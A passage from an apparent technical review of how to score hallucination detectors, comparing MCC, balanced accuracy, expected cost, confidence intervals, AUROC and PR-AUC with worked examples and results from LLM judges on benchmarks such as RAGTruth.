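Researchers also use MCC to choose between detectors or thresholds, and the prevalence of hallucinations can change which one scores higher. For example, a hypothetical sensitive detector might score higher than a strict one at one prevalence and lower at another.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1% |
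| MCC at 30% prevalence | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| MCC at 1% prevalence | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are hallucinated. The sensitive detector catches 90 of them and raises 990 false alarms, while the strict one catches 50 and raises 99 false alarms. The strict detector has the higher MCC even though it misses half the hallucinations.

Holzmann and Klar (2024) argue in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* that this is a general fault of MCC. They start from the data rather than from a finished confusion matrix, because the choice of measure influences which confusion matrix results.

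An item's density ratio is how many times as common such items are among positive cases as among negative ones. Holzmann and Klar show that, for a broad class of measures, the best possible classifier flags exactly the items whose density ratio exceeds some threshold, apart from ties. The threshold depends on the measure and usually on the prevalence.

For balanced accuracy, the threshold is always 1, so the classifier flags whatever is more typical of positives than of negatives. For accuracy, it is (1 − p)/p, which is 99 at a prevalence of 1%. Holzmann and Klar call a measure robust if the threshold stays below some fixed limit however rare the positives become and whatever the data look like. MCC, kappa and F1 are not robust in this sense. When both classes follow normal distributions, the threshold for kappa and F1 grows without limit as positives become rarer, so recall goes to zero.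 The threshold for MCC levels off, but often at a very high value.

When hallucinations are very rare, MCC is roughly proportional to (r − f)/√f, where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. A stricter threshold that cuts f to a tenth of its value therefore raises MCC even if it also halves recall.

Holzmann and Klar measured the effect in a simulation with 100,000 items. Each item had two features, drawn from a normal distribution whose center differed between positives and negatives. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates each item's probability of being positive, and then tried 999 thresholds to find the one with the highest MCC. They repeated this with fewer and fewer positives, keeping the feature distributions of positives and negatives the same.

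| Prevalence | Recall, best MCC | False positive rate, best MCC | Recall, best modified MCC | False positive rate, best modified MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 10.1% | 81% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 58% | 3.6% | 72% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 51% | 2.4% | 68% | 6.3% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.2% | 73% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 32% | 0.6% | 70% | 7.1% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the classifier with the best MCC misses more than two thirds of the positives. Keeping the old threshold would catch 77% of them but give a lower MCC. The paper's equations imply that, as prevalence approaches zero, the recall of the classifier with the best MCC approaches about 9%.

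The last two columns use a version of MCC that Holzmann and Klar modified to avoid this. They add a constant d inside the square root, both above and below:

modified MCC = (r − f) × √((d + p(1 − p)) / (d + g(1 − g)))

With d = 0 this is ordinary MCC, and as d grows it approaches informedness. A positive d keeps the denominator from shrinking toward zero when a classifier flags very little, so the classifier's score gains less from doing so. It also limits the threshold on the density ratio to 1 + 1/(2d). The table uses d = 0.1, which gives a limit of 6. Lowering d to 0.05 raises the limit to 11 and reduces recall at 1% prevalence from 70% to 64%.

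Real data showed the same pattern. Holzmann and Klar used records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom had fallen seriously behind on payments. They also made a more imbalanced version by discarding four fifths of those cases, which lowered the share to 1.4%. At the threshold with the best MCC, a gradient boosting model, which combines many decision trees, caught 48% of the cases in the full test set but only 12% in the more imbalanced one. With the modified MCC at d = 0.1, it caught 65% in the full set and 55% in the more imbalanced one.

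The higher recall comes with many more false alarms. In the simulation with 1% prevalence, the classifier with the best MCC catches about 315 of the 1,000 positives and raises roughly 600 false alarms. The classifier chosen by the modified measure catches about 704 but raises some 7,000 false alarms, around 16 more for each extra positive. The first classifier flags items with an estimated probability of at least 16.6%, which makes sense if a missed positive is about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. The second flags items with an estimated probability of at least 2.5%, which makes sense if a missed positive is about 39 times as bad.

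Holzmann and Klar have shown that MCC doesn't protect the rare class, but they haven't shown that it always should. If hallucinations really are that rare and someone has to check every flag by hand, a higher threshold may be sensible. Their criticism is strongest when the prevalence is an accident of how someone collected the data, which is the situation they designed their measure for and is common in hallucination benchmarks. The threshold that maximizes MCC then depends partly on how many hallucinations the benchmark's builders happened to include.

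Choosing d for the modified measure still takes judgment. Holzmann and Klar suggest trying several values and looking at the resulting recall and false positive rate before settling on a classifier.

### Does MCC reward skewed decisions?

In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) objects to the same square root for a different reason. Ferrer recommends measuring detectors by expected cost, which is the average penalty for their decisions after we assign a penalty to each kind of error. The normalized cost is the detector's expected cost divided by that of the better of two trivial detectors, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". A value above 1 means that the detector does worse than one that ignores the input.

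If the prices make the two trivial detectors equally costly, the normalized cost is simply the share of hallucinations missed plus the false positive rate. Informedness is then one minus the cost, and Ferrer arrives at this identity:

MCC = (1 − normalized cost) × √(p(1 − p) / (g(1 − g)))

With these weights, one missed hallucination in the English-to-Russian set counts as much as about 28 false alarms. The working detector has a normalized cost of 0.43.

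Within one dataset p is the same for every detector, so two detectors with equal cost can differ in MCC only through g. Since g(1 − g) is largest when a detector flags half the items, MCC is higher the further g is from one half, among detectors that have the same cost and do better than chance. Ferrer considers this arbitrary, because how often a detector flags items is neither good nor bad in itself. Three detectors from the paper illustrate this on 1,000 items, of which 100 are positive.

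| Missed positives | False alarms | Share flagged | Normalized cost | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 450 | 51% | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 810 | 91% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The detector that flags 91% of the items has a higher MCC than the one that flags 51%, even though only 10% are positive. The effect also occurs with balanced data. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, a classifier that gets a quarter of each class wrong has an MCC of 0.50, while one that misses half the positives and raises no false alarms has an MCC of 0.58.

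But each lopsided detector gives one kind of answer that is always right. All the items flagged by the detector that flags 1% are positive, and all the items left unflagged by the one that flags 91% are negative. The detector in the middle row gives no answer that anyone could rely on, because only 12% of its flagged items are positive, compared with 8% of the rest. The square root raises MCC for lopsided detectors because MCC includes markedness, which measures how far a detector's answers can be trusted.

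Chicco and colleagues prefer MCC to balanced accuracy for this reason. A very high balanced accuracy guarantees high recall and a low false positive rate, but precision can still be terrible, as with the medical test above. A very high MCC rules out such poor precision. They recommend MCC by default when both classes matter equally and when reliable predictions matter as much as classifying the existing cases correctly.

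They also list exceptions, advising informedness or balanced accuracy for comparing classifiers across datasets, for judging how far a classifier is from guessing, or when classifying the existing cases correctly matters more. They write that it may be best to ignore MCC altogether if the prevalence in the test data is arbitrary, because MCC won't reflect performance in the population of interest.

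The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Informedness and Ferrer's cost with these error weights measure how well a detector separates hallucinated from clean outputs. MCC measures how closely the detector's flags match the labels in a particular dataset, which depends partly on how likely a flag is to be correct there. Informedness or Ferrer's cost is usually more useful for a benchmark with an artificial share of hallucinations. For a set of outputs that resembles real use, MCC adds information that informedness leaves out, although precision would give the most important part of it more directly.

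### Five hallucinations are very few

So far we have assumed that the detector's recall and false positive rate are known exactly. In practice we estimate them from a sample, which may contain only a handful of hallucinations when hallucinations are rare.

The working detector's MCC for English-to-Russian was 0.49. It would have been 0.62 if the detector had caught one more of the five hallucinations, and 0.34 if it had caught one fewer. One more or one fewer false alarm would have changed MCC by only about 0.04, because a false alarm is an error on one of 141 clean translations, while each hallucination accounts for a fifth of the recall.

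Suppose the detector's true recall is 60%, and it is tested on five new hallucinations and 141 clean translations, again raising four false alarms on the clean ones. Its MCC could then turn out as follows.

| Hallucinations caught | Probability | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.62 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.73 |

The same detector could look nearly useless or very good by luck alone. Any other measure that includes recall has the same problem, because it depends on the same five translations.

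Choosing the threshold on the same small sample used to compute MCC also biases the score upward. Holzmann and Klar repeated their simulation 1,000 times at a prevalence of 2.5%. The highest MCC at any threshold averaged 0.53 in samples of 500 items, about 12 of them positive, and 0.42 in samples of 128,000. The small samples scored higher because the threshold was fitted to their random variation. Holzmann and Klar's modified MCC was also inflated, at 0.61 in the small samples compared with 0.53 in the large ones. An MCC is therefore more trustworthy if the researchers fixed the threshold on separate data.

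### Confidence intervals for MCC

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) derives two such methods for MCC.

Their simple method uses the delta method, a standard way of approximating the error of a quantity calculated from other estimates. It estimates how much MCC would change if each of the four cells of the confusion matrix changed slightly, then combines these changes with the expected sampling error of the cells to get a standard error. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For the working detector, the standard error is 0.18, so the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.84.

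The other method accounts for the lopsided sampling errors that arise because MCC can't exceed 1. It converts MCC to z = ½ ln((1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC)), an unbounded scale that Ronald Fisher introduced for correlations. It then calculates the interval on that scale and converts the ends back to MCC. This gives the working detector an interval of 0.07 to 0.76, which rules out little besides guessing and near-perfect detection.

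Itaya and colleagues tested both methods on a million simulated samples per setting. With 50 items, a prevalence of 10% and a true MCC of 0.8, the simple intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time, and the Fisher intervals 94%. The 94% overstates how well the Fisher method works, because it excludes the roughly 11% of samples that gave no interval. Some of those contained no positive cases, and in others every decision was right, so MCC was 1 and z was infinite. Samples in this setting had five positives on average, as many as the English-to-Russian set has.

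The textbook formula for the standard error of z, about 1/√(n − 3), does much worse. It assumes normally distributed quantities, but labels and flags are yes-or-no values. For the working detector, it would give a reassuring interval of 0.35 to 0.60. In the simulations with 10% prevalence and a true MCC of 0.8, however, its intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time, even with thousands of items.

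The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. One draws 146 translations at random from the set of 146, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. One calculates MCC for the new set, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap also works poorly with five positives. About 0.6% of the resampled sets would contain no hallucinations, so their MCC would be undefined. More importantly, every resampled set draws its hallucinations from the same five, so the bootstrap can't show how the detector would handle other kinds of hallucination.

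Comparing two detectors on the same items requires an interval for the difference between their MCCs. The two scores usually rise and fall together because an easy test set is easy for both detectors, so treating them as independent would generally make the interval too wide. Itaya and colleagues derived intervals that account for this and applied them to a tool for finding enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. The tool's developers had reported that it had a higher MCC than an earlier tool on 200 enhancers and 200 other sequences. The published figures didn't show how often both tools had made the same mistakes, so Itaya and colleagues tried the whole possible range. In every case the interval for the difference included zero. Since 400 balanced items weren't enough to distinguish these tools, a test set with five positives is unlikely to be enough to distinguish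 two detectors unless their performance is very different.

### When items come in clusters

All these intervals assume that the items are independent, which is often false for hallucinations. Sentences from one clinical note share a patient and a transcript, and tokens from one response share a prompt. If a detector processes the source incorrectly, it may misclassify many of these sentences or tokens at once.

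*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) develops intervals for MCC and other scores that allow for dependence between items in the same cluster, such as a note or a patient. The method adds up the deviations from the expected counts within each cluster, then estimates the sampling error from how much these totals vary between clusters. It assumes that clusters are independent of one another, but makes no assumption about how the items within a cluster are related.

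They simulated 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 items each, with strong dependence inside every cluster. When all items in a cluster were equally closely related, intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true MCC only 19–29% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The new intervals contained it 92–95% of the time. When the dependence was strong only between neighboring items, the intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true MCC 83–89% of the time.

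In the simulations with 50 clusters, 20% prevalence and equally related items, the true standard error of MCC was 0.051, but the ordinary formula gave 0.009. Those datasets had about 10,000 items, but the precision of the result depended mainly on the number of clusters. A bootstrap on the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues checked should therefore resample the 450 notes, not individual sentences.

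Hong and colleagues also give a formula for the number of items a test needs. This number is proportional to the variance of the score and inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected. Suppose the working detector's true MCC is 0.49, and its developers want an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that it exceeds 0.40. With its current error rates, they would need about 3,900 independent translations, about 130 of them hallucinated. They would probably need more if the translations came in clusters.

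## How do rival scores judge the same detector, and what happens at real hallucination rates?

gpt-6-sol and pplx, a cheaper model from Perplexity, have the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth but make opposite errors, and other scores do not rate them equally. Liu and colleagues compared gpt-6-sol with five decision models on 9,852 items from six datasets. A decision model is a language model that chooses among fixed answers, such as "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated", and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. Its main attraction is price. Judging the 2,675 RAGTruth responses cost $10.97 with gpt-6-sol and $0.09 with the decision model pplx, which was also nearly six times as fast.

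A third judge, the decision model jev from TypeSafe AI, has almost the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth. The table gives the published error rates and balanced accuracy, and other scores derived from the error rates and class counts.

| | pplx | jev | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated responses missed | 31.5% | 20.6% | 5.9% |
| Clean responses falsely flagged | 3.2% | 14.4% | 28.8% |
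| Balanced accuracy | 82.7% | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy | 86.8% | 83.4% | 79.3% |
| Precision | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| MCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to a percentage point of the miss rate and a percentage point of the false-alarm rate. On RAGTruth, a point is about 9 responses for misses and about 17 for false alarms, because clean responses are more common. gpt-6-sol makes about 555 errors and pplx about 352, so pplx has higher accuracy. The three judges have nearly the same F1, because pplx's high precision makes up for its low recall.

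MCC is also higher for pplx at this prevalence. Both pplx and gpt-6-sol have an informedness of 0.65, so MCC is higher for the judge whose share of flagged responses is further from one half. On RAGTruth, pplx flags 26% of responses and gpt-6-sol flags 52%. If more than about 52% of the responses were hallucinated, gpt-6-sol would have the higher MCC.

### The same judges at 5% and 1%

Hallucination rates vary so widely that RAGTruth's prevalence of 35% is a poor estimate for any particular application. The rates of 5% and 1% used here are assumed, to show what happens when hallucinations are rarer.

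The projection keeps each judge's recall and false positive rate and changes only the mix of responses. At 5% prevalence, 500 of 10,000 responses are hallucinated and 9,500 are clean. pplx correctly flags 68.5% of the 500, or about 343, and falsely flags 3.2% of the 9,500, or 304. Its precision is therefore 343 / 647, or 53%.

| Prevalence | Judge | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | MCC |
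|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | pplx | 343 of 500 | 304 | 53% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 5% | jev | 397 of 500 | 1,368 | 22% | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 5% | gpt-6-sol | 471 of 500 | 2,736 | 15% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1% | pplx | 69 of 100 | 317 | 18% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 1% | jev | 79 of 100 | 1,426 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1% | gpt-6-sol | 94 of 100 | 2,851 | 3% | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The two judges would still have equal balanced accuracy, but pplx now has a much higher F1, although their F1 scores were close on RAGTruth. At a 5% hallucination rate, a person checking the flags from gpt-6-sol would find one hallucination for about every six false alarms, while pplx raises fewer false alarms than correct flags. But gpt-6-sol also finds 128 hallucinations that pplx would miss, with 19 extra false alarms for each.

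### When the error rates don't carry over

The projection assumes that the new hallucinations are as hard to detect as RAGTruth's and that the new clean responses are as easy to recognize as clean. Two of the datasets Liu and colleagues used allow a check of this, because both contain factual contradictions but at very different rates. In FAVABench, where people marked the errors in answers from ChatGPT and Llama, 59% of the items are positive, compared with 9.6% in HADTest, where GPT-4o inserted the errors.

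On FAVABench, pplx missed 28% of the contradictions and falsely flagged 42% of the clean answers. Projecting these rates to HADTest's prevalence of 9.6% gives a precision of 15% and an MCC of 0.18. When tested on HADTest, pplx missed 41% and falsely flagged only 6%, so its precision was 51% and its MCC 0.50. The projections were far too low because the two datasets differ in much more than prevalence.

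Scores within RAGTruth also depend on which model wrote the responses. On answers from Llama 2 models, pplx had a balanced accuracy of 85% and gpt-6-sol 78%. On answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pplx fell to 54%, close to guessing, while gpt-6-sol reached 80%. The detection rate of pplx also fell more when hallucinations were subtle, from 71% of responses with an evident hallucination to 42% of those with only subtle ones. For gpt-6-sol, it fell from 95% to 78%.

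These differences weaken the case for pplx at low prevalence. If hallucinations are rare because a stronger model wrote the responses, the remaining ones may well be subtler, and pplx may miss far more than 31.5% of them. The projection is most reliable when only the proportions change, for example when the same model answers the same kinds of question but the benchmark's builders left out some of its clean answers.

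### How AUROC and PR-AUC work

So far the scores have all judged yes-or-no decisions. AUROC and PR-AUC judge how well a detector ranks outputs, so they need no threshold.

Suppose a detector scores ten outputs, two of them hallucinated, and the hallucinated ones have the second- and fifth-highest scores. Lowering the threshold past one output at a time gives these results:

| Outputs flagged | Label of the last one | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
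|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 2 | hallucinated | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | clean | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | clean | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 5 | hallucinated | 100% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 10 | clean | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. Here recall is 0 until the false positive rate reaches 12.5%, then 50% until it reaches 37.5%, and 100% after that. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 1 = 0.75.

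Counting pairs gives the same number. The ten outputs form 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one hallucinated and one clean output. The hallucinated output in second place ranks above seven clean ones, and the one in fifth place ranks above five, so the detector orders 12 of the 16 pairs correctly.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. People usually estimate the area under it with average precision, the mean of the precision values at the points where the threshold passes a hallucinated output. In the example, those values are 50% and 40%, so PR-AUC is 0.45.

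If each clean output is replaced with ten clean outputs that have nearly the same score, prevalence falls from 20% to 2.4%. The detector still orders three quarters of the pairs correctly, so AUROC stays at 0.75. But ten clean outputs now rank above the first hallucinated one and thirty above the second. Precision at those two points drops to 1/11 and 2/32, so PR-AUC falls to 0.08.

A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, while its PR-AUC is about equal to the prevalence. A PR-AUC is therefore hard to interpret unless the prevalence is reported with it.

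Neither area shows whether a detector's threshold is in the right place. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but doctors who followed the new numbers would withhold advanced surgery even from women at extremely high risk.

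### What the two areas look like in practice

AUROC and PR-AUC can be close when the classes are balanced. In the data that Van Calster and colleagues used, 49% of the tumors were malignant, and ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 and a PR-AUC of 0.89.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) reports a similar AUROC but a very different PR-AUC. Gupta and Buscaldi trained detectors on language models' internal activations to find the token where a hallucination begins. In the test set for SmolLM2, a small model, 265 of 10,985 tokens were such starting points, a prevalence of 2.4%.

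| Target | Detector | AUROC | PR-AUC | Chance level of PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Simple network (MLP) | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.024 |
| First token | BERT-CRF | 0.895 | 0.362 | 0.024 |
| Later tokens | Simple network (MLP) | 0.716 | 0.460 | 0.266 |
| Later tokens | BERT-CRF | 0.735 | 0.446 | 0.266 |

BERT-CRF combines a pretrained language model with a layer that enforces valid label sequences. Its PR-AUC for first tokens is 15 times the chance level, so it does find a signal. False alarms are still a problem, though. At its operating threshold, the simple network found 39% of the first tokens with a precision of 32%, or about 103 correct flags and 219 false ones, even though its false positive rate was only about 2%.

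The detectors have a higher PR-AUC on the later tokens of a hallucination, even though their AUROC there is much lower. Later tokens make up 26.6% of the text, so even a random ranking would get a PR-AUC of about 0.27. Comparing PR-AUC across the two targets would therefore mislead readers about which signal is stronger.

PR-AUC and AUROC can also move in opposite directions when a detector is changed. When Gupta and Buscaldi took the simple network's input activations from randomly chosen layers instead of the ones they had selected, its PR-AUC for first tokens rose from 0.330 to 0.380, while its AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854. These are single training runs, so the changes may partly be luck.

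When hallucinations are common, a detector can have a high PR-AUC and still do worse than chance. Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, tested nine detectors on five vision-language models' answers about endoscopy images. On answers from MedGemma-4B, the detector RadFlag had an AUROC of 0.37 and a PR-AUC of 0.73. Both are below chance, which is 0.5 for AUROC and, because 76.5% of those answers were hallucinated, 0.765 for PR-AUC.

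Methods like RadFlag, which look for disagreement between repeated answers to the same question, tend to rate an error as safe when the model repeats it. Models often repeat the same mistake. In one example, the model Lingshu-32B named the colon in eight of ten answers when the right answer was the cecum.

A detector that measures how uncertain Lingshu-32B was at its least certain token had an AUROC of 0.75 but a PR-AUC of only 0.62, because 44.1% of Lingshu-32B's answers were hallucinated. RadFlag's PR-AUC was 0.73, so anyone who compared only PR-AUC across the two models would prefer RadFlag, even though it ranks hallucinations below clean answers.

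PR-AUC can add information when the answers all come from a single model, where prevalence is fixed. On Lingshu-32B, averaging the uncertainty over all tokens left AUROC at 0.75 but raised PR-AUC from 0.62 to 0.75. The averaged version evidently ranks more hallucinations near the top, which matters to someone who has time to check only the most suspicious answers.

### What recent benchmarks report

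Recent benchmarks choose different main scores, sometimes for opposite reasons. Lawal and colleagues use AUROC because it is less sensitive to prevalence, which varied from 44% to 77% across their models. Gupta and Buscaldi use PR-AUC because they think AUROC can look too optimistic when positives are rare.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets, from trivia questions to code. It follows earlier work in using AUROC, which measures whether hallucinated responses get higher scores than correct ones across thresholds. AUROC suits a benchmark with so many tasks because no single threshold or prevalence would make sense for all of them.

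*OpenHalDet* excludes responses in which the model declines to answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of detectors on question answering, counts refusals as hallucinations, so the same set of responses would have a higher hallucination rate under its labels. It reports both ROC-AUC and PR-AUC and recommends PR-AUC because clean answers may outnumber hallucinated ones, but the models it tested had low accuracy on the questions.

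Labels can matter more than the choice between the two areas. *The Illusion of Progress* compared labels based on word overlap with a reference answer with labels from a language model that judged correctness. For one detector on one set of questions, switching from word-overlap labels to the language model's labels cut AUROC from 0.85 to 0.58.

Min and colleagues score detectors separately on flawed and correct solutions. For solutions that contain hallucinations they report F1 over tokens, and for correct solutions they report the share of tokens that the detector leaves unflagged. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, their largest detector scored 64.6 on the first measure and 98.7 on the second, while QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, scored 55.1 and 99.8. Their detector is better at locating errors, but it falsely flags about 1.3% of the tokens in correct solutions, six times as many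 as QwQ-32B. If most solutions are correct, the number of false alarms a user sees depends largely on the second score.

### Should PR-AUC replace AUROC when positives are rare?

The usual argument for PR-AUC is that when clean items are plentiful, a detector can raise many false alarms and still have a low false positive rate (*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, 2026), because that rate divides false alarms by the number of clean items. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, cites a 2015 study by Saito and Rehmsmeier for the point that AUROC may barely change even when a model becomes much better at finding the rare class.

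*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that predict missing connections in networks. With ten negatives for every positive, AUROC and PR-AUC often ranked the methods quite differently. The paper recommends PR-AUC as the first choice because it responds to imbalance and covers all thresholds. The disagreement shows that the choice of metric matters, but we can't tell from the rankings alone which metric is right.

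McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that imbalance is a reason to prefer PR-AUC. They rewrite both areas in terms of the false positive rate at the score of each positive case:

AUROC = 1 − mean of (false positive rate)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × mean of (false positive rate / share flagged)

In the example with ten outputs, the false positive rates at the two hallucinated outputs are 12.5% and 37.5%. Their mean is 25%, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The detector has flagged 20% of all outputs at the first hallucination and 50% at the second. Dividing each false positive rate by the share flagged gives 0.625 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.6875. Since 80% of the outputs are not hallucinated, the PR-AUC is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6875 = 0.45.

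Dividing by the share flagged gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where that share is small. McDermott and colleagues prove this by considering adjacent items ranked in the wrong order. Swapping any such pair raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises PR-AUC more when the pair is higher in the ranking. The example has two such pairs.

| Change to the ranking | AUROC | PR-AUC |
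|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Swap first and second place | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Swap fourth and fifth place | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The choice of metric should therefore depend on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend PR-AUC when false alarms are expensive and only the top of the list will get attention, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend AUROC when missing a positive case is the worse error, or when nobody knows yet how people will use the detector. Either situation could apply to a hallucination detector. An editor with only an hour needs the top-ranked items to be real hallucinations, while a hospital that wants to catch nearly every invented dose needs the hallucinations with low scores to rank higher.

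Imbalance still matters somewhat, because it makes PR-AUC depend even more on the top of the ranking. When the example has 80 clean outputs, moving the first hallucinated output above the ten clean ones ahead of it raises PR-AUC by 0.45, while moving the second one above ten clean outputs raises it by 0.01. Both moves raise AUROC by 0.06. With eight clean outputs, the corresponding gains in PR-AUC are 0.25 and 0.05.

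McDermott and colleagues also warn that PR-AUC can favor groups in which positives are more common. They simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly corrected whichever mistake would raise the chosen score most. Maximizing AUROC improved the ranking about equally in both groups, while maximizing PR-AUC mainly helped the group with more positives. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias grew as the prevalences diverged.

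RAGTruth mixes tasks in a similar way, and hallucinations are far more common in its data-to-text task than in question answering. Choosing a detector by PR-AUC over the whole set might therefore favor one that improves mainly on data-to-text. The proof behind the warning assumes accurate probabilities and a very low prevalence in one group, so it doesn't show how large this effect would be.

Two other groups defend AUROC. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, use simulations and a biology case study to argue that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance. Van Calster and colleagues do not consider AUROC misleading either. In their view, PR-AUC is usually lower than AUROC for rare conditions because it measures something different, and it combines ranking quality with an unstated assumption about how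 serious errors are. They add that no AUROC, however high, proves that a model is useful.

AUROC doesn't show how many flags will be false, as its critics say. PR-AUC doesn't show this directly either, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both metrics for this reason. In its setting, false alarms must stay below a fixed share of all flags, so it measures how much recall a classifier can reach within that limit.

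The claim that PR-AUC is better under class imbalance is often repeated without adequate support. McDermott and colleagues found it in 424 papers. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

### Putting a price on errors

Ferrer's expected cost makes the trade-off between errors explicit. If only errors have a cost, it is

expected cost = cost of a miss × prevalence × share missed + cost of a false alarm × (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

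Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and a missed hallucination a penalty of 10. At 5% prevalence, 1,000 responses contain 50 hallucinated ones. pplx misses 31.5% of them, which adds 157.5, and falsely flags 3.2% of the 950 clean responses, which adds 30.4, for a total penalty of about 188. The table gives the same calculation for the other judges and prevalences, along with the penalty for two policies that require no judge.

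| Prevalence | pplx | jev | gpt-6-sol | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (RAGTruth) | 1,131 | 819 | 394 | 647 | 3,525 |
| 10% | 344 | 336 | 318 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 188 | 240 | 303 | 950 | 500 |
| 1% | 63 | 163 | 291 | 990 | 100 |

On RAGTruth, gpt-6-sol has by far the lowest error penalty of the three judges, although it also has the lowest MCC. The penalty for pplx's misses is so high there that flagging every response would result in a lower total. At a 5% hallucination rate, pplx has the lowest penalty, and at 1% it is the only one of the three that does better than flagging nothing.

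If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the judge with the lowest weighted error changes from pplx to gpt-6-sol as prevalence rises above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Replacing gpt-6-sol with pplx raises the miss rate by 25.6 percentage points and lowers the false-alarm rate by the same amount, so the two effects cancel when clean responses are ten times as common as hallucinated ones. If a miss counted 100 times as much as a false alarm, gpt-6-sol would have a lower weighted error than pplx at any prevalence above 1 in 101.

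Giving every missed hallucination the same penalty is a simplification, because an invented dose does more harm than an invented page number. A later section covers penalties that vary with severity.

Medical researchers often express the same trade-off as net benefit, the share of true positives minus a weighted share of false positives. The weight here is one tenth, because a false alarm is a tenth as bad as a miss. At 5% prevalence, net benefit is 0.031 for pplx and 0.020 for gpt-6-sol. pplx is therefore as useful as a detector that catches 31 hallucinations per 1,000 responses with no false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues consider a measure of this kind essential for medical models, along with AUROC and a check of the probabilities. Ferrer prefers normalized cost, because net benefit doesn't show at a glance whether a detector beats the better trivial policy.

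The losses assigned to misses and false alarms also determine the right threshold. If a missed hallucination counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, a response with probability q of being hallucinated has an expected loss of 10q if left unflagged and 1 − q if flagged. Flagging has the lower expected loss when q exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

Van Calster and colleagues describe such a choice for ADNEX. A common recommendation is advanced surgery when the probability of cancer is at least 10%, which accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Doctors from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. Experts can reasonably disagree about how serious each kind of error is, so it makes sense to compare detectors over a range of thresholds.

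The cost table compares the judges at the threshold of 0.5 that Liu and colleagues used. A lower threshold might greatly reduce pplx's cost on RAGTruth. Raising the threshold would probably help gpt-6-sol less, because it made most of its errors with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

Judges can also be combined. Liu and colleagues used pplx to label the 80% of RAGTruth responses on which it was most confident, and jev to label the other 20%. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, about two points above gpt-6-sol, at 1.3% of gpt-6-sol's price. However, they had chosen the 20% share using the same responses they tested on. When they chose it using separate responses, the lead was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 3.2, so the combination may be no better than gpt-6-sol on this measure.

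### Benchmarks with extra hallucinations

Benchmark builders often use enriched sampling, which means including a higher share of hallucinations than ordinary use would produce. This saves annotation work. If 1% of outputs are hallucinated, annotators must read about 10,000 outputs to find 100 hallucinations.

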